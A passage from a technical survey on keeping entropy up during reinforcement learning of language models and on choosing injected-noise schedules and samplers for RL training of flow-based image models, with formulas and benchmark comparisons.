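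A capable base model is usually right when it is confident, so reinforcement mostly goes to tokens that were already likely. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive and entropy kept falling. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues reach a similar formula in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and point out that entropy can fall even if the trainer takes fresh samples before every update. Taking several updates on the same batch makes it fall faster.

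### Correct and wrong samples have opposite effects

In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the temperature could stop the decline in entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems, with 512 prompts per batch and eight rollouts per prompt. Changing the temperature of all the rollouts shifted the entropy curve slightly, but entropy still fell steadily at both high and low temperatures.

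The team then added 64 rollouts per update to the ordinary ones. They sampled these extra rollouts at a different temperature and filtered them by whether the answer was correct, and the filtering made a large difference.

| Temperature of the extra samples | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| High | Entropy rises, reward stays competitive | Entropy falls faster than under plain GRPO |
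| Low | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises, but reward collapses |

The covariance formula explains this pattern. High-temperature samples contain more unlikely tokens. When the answers are correct, the update reinforces those tokens and spreads the distribution out; when the answers are wrong, it makes them even less likely and narrows the distribution. Low-temperature samples consist almost entirely of likely tokens, so training on correct answers narrows the distribution and training on wrong answers spreads it out. Plain GRPO uses correct and wrong rollouts together, so the two effects of a temperature change work against each other, which may be why temperature alone did so little.

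*EntroPIC* (2025) proves that correct samples lower entropy and wrong ones raise it, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The results are compatible if the proof applies to samples from the policy's own distribution, in which likely tokens dominate. The paper's method holds entropy at a target by adjusting the relative weights of correct and wrong samples, without changing the temperature.

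#### The theorem behind SCOPE-RL

Wang, Li and colleagues prove part of the pattern for a simplified model. The policy makes a single choice from a list, with a separate logit for each option. The reward is 1 or 0, so only correct choices produce an update. The sampler draws at temperature T, but the update uses the policy's probabilities at T = 1, and each step is small enough for a first-order approximation. The change in entropy is then

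$$\Delta H(T) = -\eta \sum_{a^*} \pi^T(a^*)\, C(a^*)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, the sum runs over the correct options, $\pi^T(a^*)$ is the probability of sampling option $a^*$ at temperature T, and $C(a^*)$ is a covariance that is positive when reinforcing that option lowers entropy. The theorem states that if entropy is falling at T = 1, a slightly higher temperature makes $\Delta H$ less negative.

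In Section 1's example of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, suppose the most and least likely tokens are both correct. Reinforcing the most likely token lowers entropy, and reinforcing the least likely one raises it. Increasing the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.2 reduces the top token's share of samples from 67% to 62% and increases the bottom token's share from 9% to 12%. According to the formula, entropy then falls by about a fifth less than it does at T = 1.

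The theorem shows only that a higher temperature makes the decline smaller near T = 1, not that it can reverse it. The theorem also leaves out wrong samples and assumes that logits move independently, which they don't in a language model because its tokens share weights. The evidence for a reversal, and for the whole column on wrong answers, comes from the experiments.

#### Holding entropy at a target

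The SCOPE-RL method adds about 64 correct rollouts to each batch of 4,096, which keeps the extra samples below 2%. It sets their temperature with a simple rule:

$$T = 1 + H_0 - H, \quad \text{limited to the range } 0.8 \text{ to } 1.2$$

where $H$ is the current entropy and $H_0$ is the target. If the target is 0.5 and entropy has dropped to 0.35, the extra samples come from T = 1.15. If entropy overshoots to 0.6, they come from T = 0.9. The ordinary rollouts stay at T = 1.

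SCOPE-RL had higher average accuracy than GRPO across seven math benchmarks, with 54.8% versus 51.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 49.8% versus 47.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 69.7% versus 67.8% for Qwen3-4B. These comparisons used one training run per setting. SCOPE-RL also beat GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a test with three runs and equal numbers of rollouts, for example by 11.3% to 7.7% on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition.

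Removing either half of the method eliminated the benefit. Adding correct samples without adjusting the temperature gave an average of 51.3% and did not prevent entropy collapse. Using a mix of correct and wrong samples at the adjusted temperature did not prevent it either. Using only wrong samples raised entropy from 0.5 to above 7.

The higher entropy seems to reflect correct answers to problems that had previously given the model no reward, not just new ways of wording the same solutions. Over four passes through the data, the share of prompts where every rollout failed fell from 42% to 32% with SCOPE-RL, but only from 41% to 40% with GRPO.

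The team also used the method to vary entropy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.0% with an entropy target of 0.25, 54.8% with 0.5, 53.5% with 0.75 and 53.1% with 1. An intermediate optimum is plausible given the trade-off between discovery and slips, but there is little evidence for where it lies. More than half of 0.5's advantage over 0.25 comes from the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, and the lowest target did best on the 2024 AIME. All four targets beat plain GRPO, so the results support avoiding entropy collapse more strongly than they support any particular target.

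### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Later experiments show that a policy can become more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended higher than in a run where entropy collapsed.

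Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and accuracy varied widely across benchmarks. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five math benchmarks. If policies always gained accuracy by losing entropy, the correlation would be strongly negative on every benchmark. Only LiveCodeBench fits that pattern, and all the training was on math rather than programming.

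Timing also seems to matter. Petrenko and colleagues report that a policy's entropy over the whole run predicts its accuracy better than its final entropy does. Runs whose entropy collapsed early did worse, while runs that differed only in their last steps ended up about equally accurate. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) divides training into stages and reports that early gains came with falling entropy in wrong answers, while later gains depended on reinforcing high-entropy tokens in answers to which the model otherwise assigned high probability.

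So the curve fitted by Cui and colleagues is best read as describing what happens when nobody intervenes. They present it that way too, and they went on to propose methods for getting past the ceiling. The curve is still useful for forecasting an ordinary run, because researchers can estimate its constants early and extrapolate the rest.

Low entropy also worsens a model's overconfidence. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probabilities the model assigned to its wrong answers as well as its correct ones, and narrowed the gap between them. A bonus that preserved entropy reduced this overconfidence, and a negative bonus that sped up the loss of entropy made it worse.

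### Which training temperatures work?

Direct comparisons of training temperature are scarce, and their results depend on the task and the model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from Nvidia, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 while training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Higher temperatures improved accuracy but made entropy less steady, and training could become unstable as entropy rose out of control. They chose T = 1 with top-p 0.95 for this stage and used T = 1 again for the later stage on software bugs. They tested the finished models on reasoning tasks at T = 0.6.

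The danger here was the opposite of the one in the SCOPE-RL experiments, where entropy fell at every temperature. Nvidia attributes the benefit of exploration to the larger and noisier space of possible tokens in programming answers. Its model had also already gone through several rounds of training. A temperature that suits one model and task is therefore weak evidence of what will suit another.

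Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, tested temperatures above T = 1 on models with 1.5 billion parameters. In one pair of runs, average accuracy on four math benchmarks was 24.6% with T = 1.2 and 23.1% with T = 1. In a wider sweep on an easier dataset, training converged well only below about T = 1.4.

Finding that limit takes many runs, and the temperature that does best early on may fall behind later. Zhuang and colleagues therefore tried drawing the rollouts for each prompt at several temperatures. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 kept pace with the fastest single temperature and overtook it by step 95. Combining 1.0 with four values from 1.8 to 2.1, which would fail alone, still matched the best accuracy at T = 1. Replacing those four with values from 2.8 to 3.1 lowered accuracy from 56% to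 51%.

GRPO's arithmetic may explain this robustness. Rollouts at T = 3 are presumably almost all wrong, but the group still produces an update as long as the rollouts at lower temperatures contain some successes. The failures at T = 3 lower the group's average reward and so increase the advantage of each success. They probably add little exploration, though, so much of the sampling is wasted. The SCOPE-RL results also suggest that these high-temperature failures can speed up the loss of entropy.

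The temperature can also change during training. Raising it by 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a smooth linear increase, but raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps reduced accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the policy having too little time to settle between increases. That explanation is hard to accept without repeated runs, because all three schedules can raise the temperature at the same average rate, and the smooth one is the most gradual. Other methods vary the temperature from token to token or train a model to choose it.

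### Sampling from one distribution and updating another

The policy gradient assumes that the samples come from the policy it is updating. If the sampler runs at T = 1.2 but the update uses the probabilities at T = 1, the update weights each token by how often the sampler draws it rather than how often the policy would. In the three-token example, the least likely token appears in 12% of samples instead of 9%, so its average contribution to the update is about 29% too large.

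The trainer can correct this by importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. The least likely token then gets a weight of about 0.77, which cancels its extra appearances. With exact weights, the average update is the same as at T = 1. A higher temperature still makes rare tokens more likely to appear in a small group, but each appearance counts for less. Exact weights for whole answers are impractical because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 0.99 at each of 2,000 tokens gives a weight of about two in a billion. GRPO instead uses a separate ratio for each token, which corrects only approximately.

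Another option is to compute the update at the sampling temperature too. The update then matches the samples, but training optimizes the policy as it behaves at that temperature, which may differ from the deployment temperature. Zhuang and colleagues compared this with computing the update at a fixed base temperature and found that matching the temperatures gave better results and steadier training, especially early on, when the gradients were large.

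SCOPE-RL, by contrast, depends on the mismatch. It draws its extra samples at the adjusted temperature, but its update treats them as if they came from T = 1. When Wang, Li and colleagues corrected for the difference, in either of two ways, entropy declined again. The extra weight on rare tokens in correct answers had kept entropy up. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, because they introduced the mismatch in all of their samples, while SCOPE-RL confines it to a small number of correct answers.

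#### Policy reheating

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, avoid the mismatch by changing the model's weights. They start from a model whose entropy has collapsed to below 0.08. The model generates text, and at each position the trainer divides the model's logits by 1.2 to get a flatter distribution. The trainer then adjusts the weights, without using rewards, so that the model produces this flatter distribution at T = 1. When entropy has recovered to more than 0.12, ordinary reinforcement learning resumes from the new weights.

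Dividing the logits by a constant greater than 1 spreads probability more evenly across the tokens without changing their order. In a test of this procedure on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the ten most likely tokens at each position stayed almost the same.

The team compared this policy reheating with raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 and continuing from the same collapsed model. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts where all rollouts get the same result and allows larger increases in a token's probability. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks, with eight answers sampled per problem.

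| Continued training | Qwen3-4B: average accuracy | Qwen3-4B: pass@8 | Qwen3-8B: average accuracy | Qwen3-8B: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, unchanged | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| Sampling temperature raised to 1.2 | 30.9% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| Policy reheating | 31.5% | 46.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% |

Raising the sampling temperature produced most of the gain in average accuracy. Reheating added another 0.6 or 0.7 points, which is small for benchmarks that include three 30-problem competitions. Reheating's lead in pass@8 is larger. Both approaches start by drawing rollouts from nearly the same distribution, so if the lead is real, it probably comes from the update. After reheating, the trainer updates the same policy that generated the samples.

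#### Truncation and stale samples

Cutting off unlikely tokens creates a mismatch that importance weighting can't fully correct. It can correct for tokens that are sampled too often, but not for excluded tokens, because they never appear. The remaining tokens become more common by a factor of up to 1/p. That is an increase of at most about 5% with top-p 0.95, as in Nvidia's programming stage, and up to 43% with top-p 0.7. Two remedies in use, described in Section 1, are excluding the same tokens in the trainer and sampling without truncation.

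Even at T = 1 with no truncation, the distribution that produced the samples can differ from the policy being trained. Trainers often split a batch into several updates, and after the first update the remaining samples come from an outdated policy. Generation and training also run on different software, which may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

Rounding makes this worse. Petrenko and colleagues show that storing log-probabilities in a common 16-bit format biases the ratio between new and old probabilities upward. The clipping rule then stops probability increases too early and probability decreases too late, and both errors lower entropy. Computing the ratio at full precision removes the bias.

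One way to handle stale samples is to drop whole answers whose probabilities have changed too much. According to *CARM* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 applied this rule only to answers with negative advantages. *CARM* tested that restriction on Qwen3.5-9B. Dropping stale answers regardless of advantage gave 75.6% on three years of AIME problems, compared with 60.3% for dropping only the negative ones. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 50.6% and 42.2%. The test used *CARM*'s own measure of staleness, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's full recipe was wrong, but correct answers from an outdated policy can evidently do harm too.

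### Entropy bonuses and clipping

Temperature changes which rollouts are used for training, while the other common ways of preserving entropy change how the trainer uses them. An entropy bonus adds $\lambda H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ is the bonus's weight, so the objective increases when the policy spreads out its probabilities. Because the trainer computes entropy over the whole vocabulary, the bonus can directly raise the probability of a token that was never sampled, which a reward can't do. But it raises the probability of unlikely tokens whether or not they are useful.

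Changing the clipping rule affects only tokens that the sampler drew. The usual bounds, 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's previous probability, limit the growth of rare tokens far more than that of common ones. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the bound. DAPO raises the upper bound, typically to 1.28, which lets rare tokens in successful rollouts gain more probability.

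Jin and colleagues tested both ends of the clipping range. Raising the upper bound to 1.28 prevented entropy from collapsing and increased it instead. Moving the lower bound from 0.8 to 0.72 caused the steepest fall in entropy of any setting, because it let the trainer reduce the probability of failed tokens further. Training without clipping gave the second-highest entropy and the second-best average accuracy on math. Removing clipping may be safe only when the trainer makes few updates per batch, since additional updates amplified whichever rise or fall in entropy was already under way.

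Wang, Li and colleagues compared these approaches with their own on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over the same seven math benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.01 | 51.7% |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.03 | 51.1% |
| Entropy bonus, λ = 0.05 | 47.2% |
| Upper bound 1.3 (DAPO) | 51.9% |
| Upper bound 1.4 | 47.3% |
| Upper bound 1.5 | 46.7% |
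| KL-Cov | 52.4% |
| SCOPE-RL | 54.8% |

Small entropy bonuses and slightly wider clipping barely helped, and increasing either further did harm. Runs with more entropy also tended to become unstable. Cui and colleagues likewise found simple entropy bonuses ineffective. Jin and colleagues succeeded with a bonus that adjusts itself, which suggests that part of the problem is the fixed coefficient, which can be too weak early in a run and too strong later.

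Cui and colleagues developed KL-Cov directly from their covariance formula. It applies a KL penalty only to the small share of tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. A related method, Clip-Cov, leaves some of these tokens out of the update. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the two methods, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO did after GRPO's entropy had leveled off. It raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% on a 32-billion-parameter model. Raising the upper clipping bound gave 38.8% and 47.2%. The larger model gained more from KL-Cov, so results from small models may not carry over unchanged, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

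## How does injected noise let image and video models explore, and how much is right?

Injecting noise into a flow model makes each image follow a random path but, in theory, doesn't change the overall mix of images the model produces. Raising a language model's temperature, by contrast, changes which answers it tends to give. Injected noise helps because it makes each denoising step a random choice with a known probability, which a policy gradient can raise or lower.

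Nearly all the controlled experiments use image models. Many video generators are flow models too, so the same equations apply to them, but Liu and colleagues left video to future work when they introduced Flow-GRPO.

### Adding noise without changing the mix of images

An ODE sampler moves a partly denoised image $x_t$ along the velocity $v$ that the network predicts:

$$dx_t = v(x_t, t)\,dt$$

The marginal $p_t$ is the distribution of partly denoised images that the model could have reached at time $t$. Two samplers can have the same marginals even if individual images take different paths, just as people in a theater can swap seats without changing which seats are full. Liu and colleagues use this to build an SDE sampler with the same marginals as the ODE.

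Under the ODE, the marginal changes according to

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot (v\,p_t)$$

so probability goes wherever the velocity carries it. Random noise of size $\sigma_t$ adds another term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2 \nabla^2 p_t$, which spreads the probability out. Because $\nabla^2 p_t = \nabla \cdot (p_t \nabla \log p_t)$, this spreading has the same effect on the marginal as a steady drift away from likely images. The sampler can cancel it with an equal drift toward them, along the direction $\nabla \log p_t$, known as the score. For generation, where time runs from noise to image, the result is

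$$dx_t = v\,dt - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\, s_t(x_t)\,dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

where $s_t$ is the score and $dw$ is the random part. Despite the minus sign, the correction pulls toward likely images, because $dt$ is negative during generation.

A flow model doesn't output the score, but its velocity contains the same information. From $x_t$ and $v$, the sampler can estimate both the finished image and the noise mixed into it:

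$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

The score is then $-\hat{x}_1/t$, so the conversion needs no new network and no retraining.

A real sampler takes steps of finite length. For a step of length $\Delta$, from $t$ to $t' = t - \Delta$, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, rearrange the Flow-GRPO update as

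$$x_{t'} = (1-t')\,\hat{x}_0 + \left(t' - \frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta}{2t}\right)\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. An ODE step would mix the estimated image and the estimated noise in the proportions $1-t'$ and $t'$. The SDE step takes out a little more of the old noise and puts new noise in its place.

### How a trainer reinforces a random draw

Once the sampler has $x_t$, the only unknown in the next step is $\epsilon$. The next state therefore follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta$ depends on the network and whose standard deviation is $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}$. Its log-probability is

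$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t'} \mid x_t) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t'} - \mu_\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the mean for one of the many numbers in $x_{t'}$ is 0.30 and the sampler draws 0.52. The trainer moves the mean toward 0.52 if the finished image scores above its group's average, and away from 0.52 if it scores below. A single draw is weak evidence of what caused the score, but over many images, the updates from draws that didn't affect the reward tend to cancel out, while those from draws that did affect it add up.

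Liu and colleagues write that more injected noise increases the diversity of images and therefore exploration. That makes sense if all the rollouts in a group share one starting noise, since the injected noise then supplies all the variety. If each rollout has its own starting noise, the derivation above implies that injected noise adds no variety to the original model's images, because their distribution stays the same. It still changes how much of the variety comes from choices that the trainer can reinforce, because the starting noise comes from a fixed distribution and Flow-GRPO cannot make a good starting noise more likely. Wang and Yu list this limitation among the unsolved problems of such methods.

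For example, suppose differences in starting noise give the rewards in a group a standard deviation of 0.2, and the injected noise alone would give them a standard deviation of 0.02. Then the injected noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in reward. The training update still attributes the whole difference in reward to the injected noise, so it takes many groups to isolate the small part that the noise caused.

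### What the noise schedule does

Liu and colleagues set the size of the noise with the schedule

$$\sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

At a = 0.7, $\sigma_t$ is 2.1 at $t$ = 0.9, 0.7 at $t$ = 0.5 and 0.23 at $t$ = 0.1. The sampler therefore makes large random changes while the image is mostly noise and small ones when it is nearly finished. The formula gives an infinite value at $t$ = 1, so a program has to substitute a finite one for the first step.

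A later analysis gives a reason for this shape. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, measure denoising progress by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Injected noise undoes some progress, and the score correction has to make it up. The network therefore does extra work on top of the ordinary denoising, and errors in its predictions matter more as that extra work grows. The ratio of extra to ordinary progress is

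$$\frac{\sigma_t^2\,(1-t)}{2t}$$

With the Flow-GRPO schedule, this ratio is $a^2/2$ at every timestep, which is about 25% at $a = 0.7$, 50% at $a = 1$ and 100% at $a = \sqrt{2}$.

Dance-GRPO, a similar method from the same month as Flow-GRPO, keeps $\sigma_t$ constant, by default at 0.3. The ratio is then only 0.5% at $t$ = 0.9, where the sampler could safely try different layouts, but 40% at $t$ = 0.1, where noise damages fine details. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Dance-GRPO trained poorly, and its 30-step run became unstable.

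### How much noise worked in Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues tested different noise levels by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, to write text on signs. They used 20,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. To calculate the reward, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text by the length of the requested text, then subtracted the result from 1, with a minimum reward of 0. Writing "HELO" instead of "HELLO" would earn 0.8. Outside this test, their standard settings were a noise level of a = 0.7, a group size of 24 and 10 denoising steps.

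At a noise level of a = 0.1, the reward rose slowly. It rose faster at a = 0.7, but raising a further to 1.0 didn't help. Much higher noise ruined the images, the reward fell to zero, and training failed. GRPO can't easily recover from that, because when every image in a group scores zero, their advantages are also zero. At the standard noise level and with a KL penalty, text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

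In runs with a KL penalty, low noise also increases the penalty for a given change to the model. Substituting the schedule into the penalty formula that Liu and colleagues derive gives a penalty proportional to $(a/2 + 1/a)^2$ for a given change in the predicted velocity. This factor has its minimum of 2 at a = √2, and is 3.2 at a = 0.7 and 101 at a = 0.1. With the same penalty coefficient, a run at a = 0.1 therefore incurs about 32 times the penalty of a run at a = 0.7 for the same change.

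Wang and Yu repeated the text-rendering test and also found that a noise level of 0.7 worked best and that 0.1 was too low for training to converge properly. The two tests are good evidence that very low noise is a problem. They are weaker evidence that 0.7 is the right value elsewhere, because both used the same model family and kind of task, and especially because the useful upper limit depends on how the sampler takes its steps.

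### Why coarse steps leave extra noise

The argument that the SDE preserves the marginals assumes infinitely small steps, but Flow-GRPO trains with only 10 sampling steps. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the steps from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward, while cutting them to 5 didn't consistently help. But at 10 steps, the sampler leaves more noise in the image than it should.

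After a step to time $t'$, the image should contain noise with a standard deviation of $t'$. The Flow-GRPO update contains old noise and fresh noise, which are independent, so their variances add. Wang and Yu show that the total is

$$\sqrt{t'^2 + \frac{(\sigma_t\Delta)^2}{t} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta}{2t}\right)^2}$$

which is always larger than $t'$ when the sampler injects any noise. The cause is that the sampler works out how much old noise to remove at the start of the step and doesn't adjust for the fresh noise that arrives during it.

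In the step from $t$ = 0.5 to 0.4 with a = 0.7, the correction reduces the old noise from 0.400 to 0.351, and the sampler adds fresh noise of 0.221. The total is $\sqrt{0.351^2 + 0.221^2}$, or 0.415. The table gives the same calculation for other steps, assuming ten equal steps and the right amount of noise at the start of each.

| Step | Fresh noise added | Intended total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
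| 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.800 | 0.865 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.221 | 0.400 | 0.415 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.079 |

The last step matters most, because no later step can remove the noise it leaves. With 40 equal steps, the same formula gives final noise of about 0.019 instead of 0.079. The error also grows with a. At a = √2 and ten steps, the final noise would be about 0.19.

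These last-step figures apply only if the program adds noise at that step. The published Flow-GRPO rule makes no exception for the last step, but Liu and colleagues don't specify whether their program does. Wang and Yu show images from this sampler with visible grain that gets worse as $a$ increases, so a good deal of noise remains in practice. Some would remain even if the last step added none. In the example above, an image that reaches $t$ = 0.1 with noise of 0.131 would keep about 0.03 if the network removed only the 0.1 expected at that point.

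Researchers disagree about how much the grain harms training. Liu and colleagues saw color drift and blurred details in ten-step images, but argue that GRPO depends only on how the images in a group rank against each other. If all the images are equally grainy, their ranking may not change. Wang and Yu reply that reward models trained to judge beauty or human preference can rank noisy images wrongly. Both could be right, depending on the reward. A program that counts objects may still work on images that are too grainy for a model of visual taste to score accurately.

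### Keeping the right amount of noise

Wang and Yu propose a sampler called coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS), which splits the intended noise between old and new:

$$x_{t'} = (1-t')\,\hat{x}_0 + t'\cos\!\left(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\hat{x}_1 + t'\sin\!\left(\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\epsilon$$

$\eta$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the share of fresh noise. Since $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$, the total noise level is exactly $t'$. At the last step $t'$ is zero, so the sampler adds no noise and none is left over.

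The noise settings of CPS and Flow-GRPO aren't comparable. In the step from 0.5 to 0.4, CPS adds fresh noise of 0.356 at $\eta$ = 0.7, while Flow-GRPO adds 0.221 at a = 0.7, so it is partly a coincidence that 0.7 worked best for both.

Wang and Yu trained several open image models with each sampler. PickScore in the table is a learned model of human preference, and GenEval automatically tests whether an image has the right objects, colors and positions.

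| Model and reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 57.9% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval with KL penalty | 63% | 97% | 97% |

CPS helped most with the preference reward, as expected from the argument about misjudged images. But the comparison doesn't test that argument cleanly, because accuracy on the other two tasks was already near its maximum. FLUX.1-schnell also gained about as much from CPS as FLUX.1-dev did, even though it used only four denoising steps, where excess noise is worst, and FLUX.1-dev used six.

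The two methods also differ in their updates. The Gaussian log-probability divides by the variance of the fresh noise, which is zero at CPS's last step, so Wang and Yu dropped the division. CPS didn't converge when they kept it. When they also dropped it from Flow-GRPO, training was faster at first but ended at a similar reward, so this change probably doesn't explain CPS's higher final scores.

### The objection to CPS

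Zou and colleagues agree that Flow-GRPO leaves too much noise, but show that the images can still be wrong when the amount of noise is right. This is because the network's estimate, $\hat{x}_0$, is an average over all the finished images that could still result. Suppose a partly denoised image contains no information about whether a cat will face left (−1) or right (+1). The network's best estimate is then 0, a blend of the two.

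At $t'$ = 0.5, a correct mixture of image and noise has a variance of 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 1, or 0.5. A sampler that replaced all the old noise with fresh noise and combined it with the image estimate of 0 would produce a variance of only 0.25, all from the noise. Its output would have the intended amount of noise but no spread between the two kinds of image. Keeping old noise helps prevent this, because the image and noise estimates together still determine $x_t$ exactly.

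Smaller steps don't fix this error in CPS, though they normally would. At $\eta$ = 0.7, each CPS step replaces 79% of the noise variance however short the step is, so a run with more steps replaces the noise more often. Zou and colleagues demonstrate this with points on two rings, each of which should receive half of the samples. CPS puts too few on the outer ring, and the share doesn't approach one half even with 1,280 steps. Unlike CPS, Flow-GRPO's sampler has too much noise when the steps are large but converges to the correct distribution as they shrink.

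Wang and Yu chose not to scale the noise with step length because they wanted varied samples. They also describe a version that does scale it, and prove that Flow-GRPO's update approximates that version for small steps.

### The PRECISE sampler

PRECISE starts from the same SDE as Flow-GRPO but solves each step differently. The usual method holds the velocity and the score fixed throughout a step. Fresh noise changes both at once, so they are out of date almost immediately. Zou and colleagues instead hold the estimate of the finished image fixed, reasoning that a network trained to remove noise should give nearly the same estimate after a little more noise arrives. The equation then has an exact solution:

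$$x_{t'} = (1-t')\,\hat{x}_0 + t'\rho\,\hat{x}_1 + t'\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\epsilon, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{t'(1-t)}{t(1-t')}\right)^{\eta^2/2}$$

Here $\eta$ plays the same role as $a$ in the Flow-GRPO schedule. The total noise is again exactly $t'$, so PRECISE has the same general form as CPS. Unlike in CPS, $\rho$ approaches 1 as the step gets shorter, so short steps replace little noise. At the default $\eta = 1.5$, the step from 0.5 to 0.4 replaces 60% of the noise variance, while a step a quarter as long, from 0.5 to 0.475, replaces 20%.

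The loss of spread that affects CPS can therefore still affect PRECISE at ten steps, but it disappears as the steps shrink. To check the approximation, Zou and colleagues compared single steps with a reference that split each step into 400 smaller ones. Over eight steps on each of eight images, PRECISE's average error was 0.048, compared with 0.485 for the usual method at the same noise level. PRECISE's error was largest near the finished image, where the estimate changes quickly relative to the remaining noise. The noise level was about twice Flow-GRPO's default, so the usual method would do better at its normal setting.

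They then trained models on a combination of three learned rewards, including PickScore. All runs of a given model and step count had the same number of updates, except Dance-GRPO's unstable 30-step run, which is not in the table.

| Model and denoising steps | Flow-GRPO | CPS | PRECISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 10 steps | 23.24 | 23.67 | 23.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 30 steps | 23.23 | 23.29 | 23.42 |
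| FLUX.2 Klein 4B, 20 steps | 22.59 | 22.49 | 22.79 |

PRECISE had the highest PickScore each time, and in the two Stable Diffusion setups it reached the best earlier scores on the three rewards with 13% to 53% fewer updates. Its lead over CPS is small at ten steps, and each setup had only one training run per sampler, so differences of this size could be partly luck. On ImageReward, which was not part of the training reward, Flow-GRPO scored 1.63 at ten steps and PRECISE scored 1.62.

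The stronger evidence comes from varying the settings. When Zou and colleagues trained on PickScore alone with 6, 10, 20 and 30 steps, PRECISE led at every step count. Its lead was largest at six steps, where Flow-GRPO did much worse. PRECISE also worked about equally well at $\eta$ = 1, 1.5 and 2, and less well at 0.5 and 2.5. Flow-GRPO's usual setting of 0.7 is below that good range, although the two settings measure the same thing. This is probably because Flow-GRPO has to keep the noise low to avoid grain, while a more accurate sampler can explore further before the images deteriorate.

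A test that changed Dance-GRPO into PRECISE in two stages separates the effects less well. Replacing the step rule raised PickScore by 0.83, and then replacing the constant schedule raised it by another 0.49. But the first stage also raised the noise from 0.3 to 0.7, so the 0.83 includes the effect of more exploration.

### Which distribution should training aim for?

Work on samplers asks how much noise produces the highest reward in a reasonable time. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, ask which noise schedule leads to the right distribution of images when a trainer combines a reward with a KL penalty. For language models, the ideal result of such training is

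$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp(r(x))$$

where $r$ is the reward, scaled to set its strength against the penalty. This tilted distribution favors outputs with high rewards but keeps the original model's proportions among outputs with equal rewards. If a model draws dogs and cats equally often and dogs earn a reward of 1 and cats 0, the target is $e/(e+1)$, or about 73% dogs.

Image models can miss this target because of the starting noise. The KL penalty applies to the denoising steps, and training can't change how often each starting noise occurs, so it adjusts the images that follow from each starting noise separately. Suppose half of the starting noises lead to an image of a dog 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Training can raise these figures to at most 96% and 23%, for an average of 60% instead of the target of 73%. If the starting noise determined the image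 completely, this kind of training would have no effect, and the average would stay at 50%.

The bias disappears if the starting noise has no influence on the finished image. Every starting noise then leads to a dog half the time, and the trainer can raise all of them to 73%. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a process memoryless. For the flow models discussed here, their memoryless noise schedule is

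$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}$$

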